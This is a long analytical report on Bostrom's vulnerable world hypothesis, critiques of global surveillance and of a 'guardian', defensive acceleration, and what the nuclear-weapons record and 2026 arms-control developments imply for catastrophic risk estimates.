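Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who causes the harm and why. "Easy nukes" is his example of a Type-1 vulnerability, where individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction. How easy an attack has to be depends on how much damage one success does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year producing a disease that would kill billions after a single release, civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

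In "safe first strike", a Type-2a vulnerability, mass destruction is still difficult, but powerful actors have strong reasons to cause it. During the Cold War, nuclear submarines made each superpower confident that it could retaliate after an attack. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The side that struck first would have escaped almost unharmed, so two governments that both wanted peace might have gone to war out of fear. A race to build superintelligence could create the same kind of vulnerability, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

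Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario is a Type-2b vulnerability, in which many people's actions together cause devastation though no single actor does much harm. He imagines a climate so sensitive that emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three, while each person who burns fuel still benefits from doing so. If some profitable action would devastate civilization once half the world's people took it, Bostrom thinks a gain of less than 1 percent of annual income might tempt that many.

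The last kind, Type-0, is an accident that nobody wanted or expected. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but they could be mistaken. American scientists correctly calculated that the first nuclear explosion, in 1945, would not set fire to the atmosphere. But they expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing.

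An accident counts as Type-0 only if well-coordinated actors would also have gone ahead. If the Manhattan Project had known that its bomb had a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and had tested it anyway for fear that Germany would get one first, the resulting accident would not be Type-0, because rivalry would have caused it.

| Vulnerability | Who causes the harm | What would prevent it |
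|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (Type-1) | A few people with apocalyptic motives | Preventive policing everywhere, and global governance if some states refuse to do it |
| "Safe first strike" (Type-2a) | Powerful actors, usually states, with ordinary motives | Global governance |
| "Worse global warming" (Type-2b) | A great many people, each doing slight harm | Global governance, with strict policing only in special cases |
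| "Surprising strangelets" (Type-0) | People who believe they are acting safely | More caution from whoever acts first and from everyone who follows |

A guardian could enforce rules against every kind of harm in the table except accidents. To prevent accidents, it would have to understand the dangers better than human scientists do. A superintelligence probably would, but it might also run experiments that no human had thought of.

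### Policing, governance and the Panopticon

Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds them too weak. Stopping technological progress altogether would itself be an existential catastrophe by his definition. He favors slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls "differential technological development". This gives the world more time, but it is not a lasting solution if destruction remains easier than protection.

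Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would cut the risk from "easy nukes" technologies by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization, because the next such weapon might let one person kill a million people, a billion or everyone. Halving the number of attackers saves civilization only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each of three powers of ten, the chance of that is about 10 percent. With six powers of ten, it is about 5 percent.

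The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom illustrates how far policing could go with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the video and sound in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both humans and AI monitor the officers.

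He calculates that a system costing about $140 per person per year could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. That would be roughly $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks technology may soon make the $140 price possible, but it leaves out the loss of freedom. People who know they are always being recorded may stop saying anything unusual, and a despot with such a system could put down any rebellion.

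A global enforcement system might have to exist before anyone knew it was needed. Someone could publish a simple method of mass destruction online, and governments might have only hours or days to respond. They could build the system in advance and keep it on standby, but Bostrom concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests a design that operates only if several independent parties agree, but leaves open how well this would work in practice.

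Total surveillance within each country would not make a divided world safe, because a state that controls everything inside its borders can still attack its neighbors. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Better policing could therefore reduce the danger from terrorists while increasing the danger from states. He thinks general protection from devastating technologies also requires strong global governance.

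Bostrom gives no overall verdict on surveillance or on a unipolar world, though many readers have taken the paper as a plea for worldwide surveillance. He says that the hypothesis is a reason for both, that the reason is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and that he has said almost nothing about the reasons against. The hypothesis also justifies only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to resolve conflicts that would otherwise devastate civilization. A strong treaty organization, a dominant superpower or a guardian could each have that power, so even someone certain of the hypothesis would need further arguments to prefer the guardian.

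### From the number of attackers to a hazard rate

A short formula shows how a hazard rate could follow from facts about attackers. Let *N* be the number of people able to attempt a devastating attack, *s* the share of them who want to, *q* the chance that one of these succeeds in a given year, and *x* the share of devastating attacks that lead to existential catastrophe. The chance of at least one existential catastrophe in a century is then

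m = 1 − e^(−100 × N × s × q × x)

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they had an easy way to do it, whatever the punishment. That would be at least 8,000 people today. The table uses his one in a million for *s*. The other values, 1 percent a year for *q* and one in fifty for *x*, are invented for illustration.

| People able to attack | Of whom willing | Chance of a devastating attack in a century | Hazard rate *m* |
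|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 2% |
| 100 million | 100 | Almost 100% | 86% |

If a dangerous skill spreads from a few specialists to the general public, the hazard rate can go from negligible to overwhelming even if no one's motives change. Policing can lower *q*, the chance of success, but it has to be extremely effective. With 100 million capable people, stopping 99 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would still leave a hazard rate of 2 percent a century. Lowering it to 0.1 percent would require stopping 1,999 out of every 2,000.

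A few powerful actors can be as dangerous as a million ordinary people. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had a one in 1,000 chance of starting a nuclear war in any given year, the chance of a war within a century would be 59 percent. "Safe first strike" is alarming because more than one in a million actors would be willing to attack once attacking is in their interest.

The formula assumes that attackers act independently and that their numbers stay constant, and neither assumption is quite true. People with advanced training may be less inclined to mass murder than the average person, which would lower the rate. One spectacular attack could inspire imitators, or it could frighten governments into effective defenses. The formula also leaves out people who cause harm without intending it. Bostrom notes that when many people can each take a drastic step alone, such as publishing a weapon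 design, somebody will probably take it even if almost all of them think it unwise. He and his co-authors call this the "unilateralist's curse".

### Whether destruction is getting easier

The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He has never seen data showing that they do more damage over time with guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for a trend in 2018 and found no strong one. Sandberg calculated that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and heavier weapons need large support teams.

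Hanson is probably right about the past, but Bostrom worries about a single invention that breaks the pattern. A chart of bomb sizes drawn in early 1945 would have given little warning of Hiroshima. A reader commented under Hanson's post that the cost per death also matters little to thieves, who do not pay for the weapons they steal.

A related argument is that if some easily made substance could destroy the world, nature would have produced it by accident long ago. Nielsen replies that natural processes are random and have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. A person who understands the physics can search them deliberately, and most dangerous new weapons have come from such searches.

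Hanson also worries about reasoning from extreme cases, citing the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law". Unlikely disasters that call for more governance have to be weighed against unlikely disasters that more governance would cause, and both are very hard to estimate. The table above shows this difficulty, since the hazard rate varies by a factor of more than 4,000 depending on the number of capable people, which nobody knows.

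AI could increase that number by teaching novices skills that used to take years to learn. The best evidence comes from biology, where leading language models now outperform experts on benchmark tests of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models, and registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group. They found no significant difference between the groups on the main measure of success in what they describe as the largest public randomized trial of its kind.

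The result weakens any argument that benchmark scores alone show an increase in the number of capable attackers. Laboratory work depends on manual skill and tacit knowledge, which written tests do not measure, and a beginner may not know what to ask or how to use the answer.

The trial still does not rule out a modest effect. If one novice in ten succeeded without AI, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of that rate more than half the time. The models date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The participants were also beginners, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same models. The trial suggests that in 2025 AI had not yet made large numbers of untrained people capable, but it leaves open how many AI will enable later.

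### Looking into the urn

Another criticism of the urn, made by Ćirković in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, is that it makes technological change look random. He thinks people should look into the urn, find the black balls and leave them there. He proposes a map of all possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, that would show which lines of research lead to dangerous ones. He compares the task to repairing a car, where the owner despairs at the thousands of parts but a mechanic knows roughly how they fit together and where to look. He admits that the map would be enormously complex, but argues that anyone who says it is impossible bears the burden of proof.

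Bostrom's metaphor of inventions as balls drawn from an urn allows for some foresight. He suggests that a ball's texture might give a clue to its color, which represents how harmful the technology is, and that elastic bands might tie some balls together, so that drawing one brings out others. His policy of slowing dangerous technologies makes sense only if people can partly predict which ones will be dangerous.

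A good map of dangerous technologies would both help and endanger a divided world. Governments could avoid a dangerous line of research if they all agreed to, but each would also learn where to find a new weapon. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself spread dangerous information. Nielsen thinks this happened with AI, where early warnings about its dangers seem to have inspired several power-seeking people to found what are now the leading companies. A guardian would have an advantage because it could use the map without having to publish it.

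Ćirković also argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, because totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the people who would destroy civilization. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect" after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If he is right, a surveillance state would make attacks harder but also make more people want to attack. If oppression doubled the number of would-be attackers, the police would have to stop half of their attacks to return the risk to its original level. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect, and Bostrom's estimate that motives matter little suggests that the effect would have to be large to change the comparison.

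Some defenders of political liberty and fast progress accept the urn but draw the opposite conclusion. They assume that every dangerous technology has an antidote, such as cheap vaccines or better protective equipment for an engineered disease. The danger then lasts only until the antidote arrives, and faster progress shortens the wait. Suppose the antidote comes ten years after the weapon, and the risk of catastrophe in between is 5 percent a year. The total risk over the ten years is about 40 percent. If progress were twice as fast, the wait would be five years and the total risk about 23 percent.

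This argument assumes that every weapon has an antidote. If one does not, faster progress only brings that weapon sooner. Distributing an antidote is also much harder than discovering it, because a defense may have to work everywhere all the time, while a weapon has to work only once in one place. Faster progress could still be worthwhile if we value every century that humanity survives, but it would not lower the risk from a weapon that nobody can counter.

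The same people distrust governments that try to choose which technologies to slow. A ban on a cheaper way to enrich uranium would stop law-abiding power companies but do little to stop a government willing to ignore it, so the most dangerous users would have the technology to themselves. This is a serious problem for treaties in a divided world, but less of one for a guardian that could enforce its ban on everyone. Their other objection is stronger against a guardian. When one company or country wrongly abandons useful research, others can pursue it, but a single authority's mistake would apply everywhere and might last a very long time.

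### Defense without a central authority

If defense became easier than attack, a divided world could be safe without a world police force. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed making this a goal. Fortune (2023) describes his first essay on the subject, "My techno-optimism", as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin (2025) develops the idea in *d/acc*, which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that protect people better than they help attackers, and choosing those that do not depend on a central authority.

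His main example is a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has caught earlier outbreaks, and air filters are already slowing the spread of disease indoors. People carry testers that detect the new virus in the air. About 60 percent wear a mask when their tester finds the virus and stay home when they test positive, and the disease dies out within two months. For example, if each infected person would otherwise infect four others, filters might cut that to two. If 60 percent of people then neither caught the virus nor passed it on, the number would fall to 0.8, and an outbreak shrinks when that number is below one.

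Like the disease defenses on Shulman's list, these work no matter who the attacker is, so nobody has to find the one person in a million who would release a virus.

Buterin objects to Bostrom's freedom tag, arguing that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He says that research funded by several major governments may have caused the Covid pandemic (a disputed possibility), and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He expects that if superintelligence causes a disaster, a military will most likely be responsible, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

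He also concedes that where attack is easier than defense, a decentralized society constantly risks catastrophe, or a permanent takeover by somebody posing as its protector. A multipolar world that failed to defend itself might therefore become a singleton, probably one that nobody had designed with care.

Defensive technology cannot deal with every vulnerability. Bostrom thinks there may never be an adequate defense against nuclear weapons. Better filters and vaccines would not stop people from emitting greenhouse gases or remove a state's incentive to strike first with other weapons.

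Nielsen adds that markets provide too little safety, because a company that makes the world safer cannot charge everyone who benefits. He thinks neither Bostrom nor Buterin has explained how to make protective technology profitable. One remedy he considers is a tax on the harms that AI causes, similar to a carbon tax.

One criticism of his first essay that Buterin found especially compelling was that building a well-defended world may take decades, while superintelligence could arrive within a few years. He would first make people legally liable for damage done with AI, including the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. If that were not enough, he would want humanity to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies, at least one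 without military ties, all signed a permission every week. The signatures would unlock every chip or none, so no government could shut down its rivals' machines and keep its own running.

This switch would be a limited form of global enforcement, covering one kind of hardware and leaving consumer devices alone. The world would remain multipolar, because several bodies would have to agree to use the switch, but it would have partly left the semi-anarchic default condition. However, someone would have to make every major chip manufacturer and government take part, because one large supplier outside the system could defeat it.

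Defenses and partial controls like these limit how much risk a guardian could remove. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that some future technology would cause an existential catastrophe in a divided world that made no special effort to prevent one, and that better defenses and narrow controls would halve that risk. A perfect guardian could then remove at most the remaining 10 percent. If creating it carried an extra 10 percent risk, total risk would not fall.

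## What the nuclear age shows about managing danger without a world authority

So far, this report has used illustrative numbers about imaginary weapons in place of a measured hazard rate for a divided world. Nuclear weapons provide a real record, and the longest test of decentralized management for any dangerous technology. Rival governments have had the means to wreck civilization since the middle of the twentieth century, no higher authority has been able to disarm them, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on August 9, 1945.

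### What governments tried

Efforts to control nuclear weapons began with a proposal for a world authority. In March 1946 a committee under the American official Dean Acheson, advised by a board that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, issued the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Its members thought inspection alone would fail, because a country could build a lawful power program and quickly turn it into a weapons program. They wanted an international agency to own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Inspectors would then not have to guess a country's intentions, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation.

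The financier Bernard Baruch took a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added that no great power could veto the punishment of a violator, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying all bombs first and setting up controls later. Whichever side moved first would have had to trust the other to follow. A UN commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

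Historians still disagree about how seriously Washington meant the Baruch Plan, its 1946 offer to put atomic energy under international control. Stalin already had a bomb program and would probably have refused any plan that let foreigners own nuclear plants on Soviet soil. Conditions for agreement were unusually favorable, since only one country had the bomb, it had only a handful, and memories of Hiroshima were fresh. The plan's failure is only one case, but it suggests that rivals will rarely agree to create a world enforcer, even for a single technology.

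The United States did not turn its lead into world rule either. It was the only country with the bomb for four years, during which the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Harry Truman's government never tried this. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, too few to be sure of victory, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. NSC-68, a 1950 American planning paper, rejected preventive war partly because it might not force a surrender and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant.

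The American nuclear monopoly shows that a country with a powerful new weapon does not always use it to seize supremacy. But it is weak evidence about superintelligence, because one of the two reasons the United States held back was that its lead was not decisive enough.

After the first Soviet test in August 1949, safety came to depend on deterrence. Each superpower tried to acquire a *secure second strike*, the ability to retaliate even after suffering a surprise attack. American submarines carrying nuclear missiles made this much easier from 1960. When both sides have a secure second strike, neither gains by attacking first, which is the opposite of Bostrom's "safe first strike". Deterrence doesn't require a world authority, but it does require every nuclear government to keep control of its own forces and read its warning systems correctly for as long as the weapons exist.

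Governments also limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the five states that had already tested a bomb promised to work towards disarmament, and the other members promised not to build one. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the warheads they inherited from the Soviet Union.

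This success depended partly on each superpower restraining its own allies. The United States, for example, used its leverage over South Korea and Taiwan to make both abandon weapons programs. The world had two dominant powers for most of the nuclear age, so the period is weaker evidence about a world with many equal powers.

The two superpowers also negotiated limits on their own weapons. The world's stock of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and had fallen to an estimated 12,187 by January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's annual assessment, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Most of that fall followed the end of the Cold War, so treaties explain only part of it.

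### Three near misses

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the best-known account, by crew member Vadim Orlov, the exhausted captain thought war had begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo, but a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him down.

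Historians can document the depth charges, the torpedo and the surfacing, but they are less sure how close the captain came to firing. Another submarine commander on the same mission doubted Orlov's story, and Arkhipov himself placed the most dangerous moment later, after B-59 had surfaced and American aircraft were firing warning shots near it. In both versions, the captain could plausibly have mistaken a signal for an attack.

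On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably fooled the satellites. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors would have had minutes to check his report against ground radar, which showed nothing. A different officer might therefore have passed on the warning without causing a war.

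Six weeks later, NATO ran an exercise called Able Archer 83, which rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. In 1990, a secret review for the American president concluded that the United States might unknowingly have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used Eastern Bloc archives to argue that Soviet leaders never expected an attack, which would mean that Able Archer was not a near miss.

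A long list of such incidents could mean that humanity has been lucky or that the safeguards work. Suppose there have been *n* incidents in 81 years and none led to nuclear use. A simple estimate of the chance that the next incident will do so is 1/(n + 2), and incidents occur at a rate of n/81 a year. Multiplying the two gives an estimated risk of nuclear use of 0.7 percent a year for three incidents, 1.0 percent for ten and 1.2 percent for a hundred. Finding more near misses barely changes the result, because each one that ended safely also lowers the estimated risk per incident. To learn more, researchers have to study how each incident ended and how much depended on one person.

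### What 81 quiet years can prove

The simplest assumption is that every year carries the same chance *p* of nuclear use in war. The chance of 81 years without nuclear use is then (1 − p)^81, which falls below 5 percent once *p* is above about 3.6 percent. That figure is the 95 percent upper bound on the annual risk, and higher risks are hard to reconcile with the record. The "rule of three", a statistical shortcut that divides three by the number of years without use, gives nearly the same bound, 3.7 percent.

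A best guess also requires an assumption about how likely each value of *p* was before any evidence came in. Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value as equally likely. His rule adds one to the number of events and two to the number of trials, which gives 1/83, or about 1.2 percent a year. Another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, halves this to 0.6 percent. If we also count 1945, when the United States used the bomb, Laplace's rule gives 2.4 percent. With so little data, reasonable choices of starting assumption and first year change the estimate by a factor of four.

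The table shows why the record cannot establish that the risk is small.

| Chance of nuclear use per year | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one use in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

If the annual risk of a nuclear attack were 1 percent, an attack within a century would be more likely than not, yet the world would still have had a 44 percent chance of avoiding one since 1945. That record is only about twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.1 percent, and lowering the risk further to 0.01 percent makes almost no difference. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the annual risk is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 years without an attack.

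Averaging over all the annual risks that Laplace's method allows gives a 55 percent chance of nuclear use in the next hundred years. Applying 1.2 percent to every year would give 70 percent, which overstates the danger, as this shortcut does whenever the annual risk is unknown.

The danger also varied from year to year after 1945. For the first four years, nobody could retaliate against the United States with a nuclear weapon, so those years provide no evidence about mutual deterrence. Leaving them out raises the upper bound to 3.9 percent. The Cuban crisis made 1962 much riskier than 1995, and an average over such different years is a poor guide to the 2030s if the conditions that produced the quiet years are changing.

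### Whether survivors can trust the record

If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the record, so any civilization that looks back finds that it has survived, whatever the risk was. On this view, a record without nuclear war is no more reassuring than a survey on the safety of Russian roulette that interviews only living players. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) called the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow" in a paper of that name.

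How much this matters depends on how many people a war would have left alive. Suppose a person reasons as if they were picked at random from everyone who might be alive today, and compares a world with a 0.1 percent annual risk with one at 2 percent. Without correcting for the shadow, the record favors the safer world by about 4.7 to one. If a war would have halved the number of people now alive, the ratio falls to 2.9 to one, and if it would have left only a quarter, to 2.0. The record stops being evidence only if a war would have left nobody. In one of the grimmer estimates, by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022), famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. That would leave over a quarter of humanity, so the record would still provide some evidence.

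There have also been no small nuclear attacks since 1945. A single bomb in the Korean War, or a few between India and Pakistan, would have left almost everyone alive, so the anthropic shadow cannot explain why we see none. Their absence is good evidence that governments are reluctant to use nuclear weapons at all.

Some philosophers, including Teruji Thomas in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), deny that the shadow biases estimates from the historical record. In a familiar example that supports this view, a prisoner who survives a firing squad could never have observed his own death, yet he has excellent reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. If Thomas is right, the 81 years count in full as evidence. Either way, survivorship makes less difference to the estimate for nuclear war than the choice between Laplace's starting assumption and Jeffreys's. It matters more for dangers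 that would leave no survivors, such as an engineered disease that killed everyone.

### Estimates built from the causes of war

Because the overall record is so short, some researchers break nuclear war into steps and estimate the chance of each. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the cryptographer Martin Hellman considered only wars that begin with a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. He counted three events in about fifty years that could have started such a crisis, one of which did, for a rate of 2 percent a year. He put the chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent, and gave the same range for the chance that one use would grow into full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a 0.02 to 0.5 percent chance of such a war each year.

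The first step rests on a single event and the next two are judgments, which is why the result spans a factor of 25. Hellman's method lets a critic see which number to dispute. Someone who believes that leaders would stop after the first explosion, for example, can lower the last factor without changing the others.

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) examined a different route to war in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*. They built a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a disaster and works back through the events that would have to combine to cause it. In theirs, a warning system produces a false alarm, officers fail to recognize it in time, and a leader launches missiles believing an attack is under way. They based the frequency of serious false alarms partly on published American figures from around 1980.

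The model's average estimates were roughly 1 to 2 percent a year, with ranges from far below a tenth of a percent to several percent. They depended heavily on whether leaders would act on an alarm in calm times or only during a crisis. The model relies on old data from one country because neither government publishes how often its newer systems fail.

*A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 14 routes to nuclear war and 60 historical incidents. False alarms between Russia and the United States account for only some of those routes, so an estimate for one route does not give the total probability of nuclear war.

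Panels of forecasters give lower numbers. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) asked specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events) how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among specialists and 1 percent among superforecasters.

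| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, 81 quiet years | Any nuclear use in war | 1.2% |
| Barrett and colleagues, average | Accidental war between the United States and Russia | About 1–2% |
| Hellman | Full-scale war after a crisis like Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
| Specialists, 2024 | At least ten million deaths | About 0.24% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | At least ten million deaths | About 0.05% |

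The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. A single bomb used on a battlefield, for example, would count only in the first row. The rest of the spread is disagreement about the risk. Barrett's average for one kind of accident is several times the specialists' figure for all large nuclear disasters, so they cannot both be right about the typical year.

Expert opinion also deserves some caution. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar surveyed specialists, whose average estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years was 29 percent. No attack occurred, but an event with a 29 percent chance usually does not happen, so this is only mild evidence that the specialists were too worried. The gap between specialists and superforecasters also suggests this.

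### From nuclear war to existential catastrophe

The divided world's hazard rate *m* counts only existential catastrophes, so none of these rates measures it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. He thinks a major war is far more likely, but expects some people to survive even a severe nuclear winter, in places such as New Zealand.

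If the chance of some nuclear use in the next century is 55 percent, Ord's figure implies that about one such event in 550 would end in existential catastrophe. If the share were one in twenty, nuclear weapons alone would put *m* at nearly 3 percent. This share matters most, but 81 years without a nuclear war provide no evidence about how often one would end in existential catastrophe.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament, published in 2023, specialists gave an 8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.55 percent chance that they would cause extinction. Superforecasters gave 4 percent and 0.074 percent. These forecasts imply that about one in 15 such disasters would lead to extinction by the specialists' estimates, and one in 54 by the superforecasters'. Both shares would have been lower if the question had also counted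 smaller nuclear attacks.

Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war, 0.1 percent a century, equals the hazard rate of the guardian in the running example, so that guardian would offer no net protection if nuclear war were the only danger. Even a guardian that never failed would need about 105 centuries to offset a 10 percent risk incurred in creating it. Anyone who accepts Ord's estimate therefore has to justify a guardian by the dangers of other technologies, and Ord attributes nearly all of his one-in-six total risk to sources other than nuclear war.

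### Arms control at the end of 2026

Many of the arrangements behind the quiet years have stopped working. The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026), the pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020, long before the limits lapsed, and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 each country relied largely on its own intelligence.

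New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without legally binding limits. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits informally, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Washington had not replied by the time it expired. Donald Trump rejected the offer the same day and called for nuclear experts to work on a new and better treaty, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026).

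In May the NPT's members failed to agree on a final document at their review conference, for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the deadlock largely to one paragraph on Iran. The United States insisted on keeping a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The negotiators had already dropped a direct call for a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The treaty remains in force, but the conference's president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

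Nuclear arsenals are starting to grow again. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count about 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Russia and the United States keep most of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that are on high alert. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, although even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of either superpower's stockpile. Deterrence held during open combat between two nuclear states in May 2025, when India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation.

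On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping held the first three-way summit of its kind in Shenzhen. They repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration contained no timetable, and Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports.

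China has long refused to negotiate limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat that condition in his published remarks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), but the omission may or may not signal a change. These governments have broken off talks easily in the past. Washington ended its strategic dialogue with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine, and Beijing dropped its talks with Washington after a single meeting in November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by its director Daryl Kimball, calls the new promise useful but "woefully insufficient" and notes that the five recognized nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. Kimball's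 organization campaigns for disarmament, but no official at the summit claimed that negotiations on limits had begun.

Moscow and Washington still carry out some of the older safeguards, such as warning each other before missile launches. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* begins its analysis of what could follow Shenzhen with these measures. On September 11, 2001, American officials used the two countries' risk reduction centers, which are staffed around the clock, to assure the Kremlin that the US military alert was not aimed at Russia. China has a launch-notification agreement with Russia but none with the United States, though it voluntarily gave Washington advance notice of missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

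These communication channels probably do more to prevent an accidental war than New START's ceilings did, because a false alarm is about as dangerous with 1,550 deployed warheads as with 2,500. Limits and inspections matter more over decades, because without them each government plans for the worst it can imagine from the others. The end of New START therefore gives little reason to raise the estimate for 2027 but more reason to raise it for the 2040s, especially if a third large arsenal forces each power to prepare for two opponents at once.

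Supporters of a guardian can fairly point out that none of these arrangements maintains itself. A treaty that lowers the risk in one decade may be gone in the next, and the "dialogue" of 2026 takes up issues that governments had already addressed. But peace lasted through several earlier collapses of arms control, so treaties cannot be the only thing that has kept it.

### How far the record carries over

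Nuclear weapons are an easy case in some respects. Building them takes scarce material and large plants, so outsiders can usually detect a program. Only governments have ever built them, and each of those governments has territory and a population to lose.

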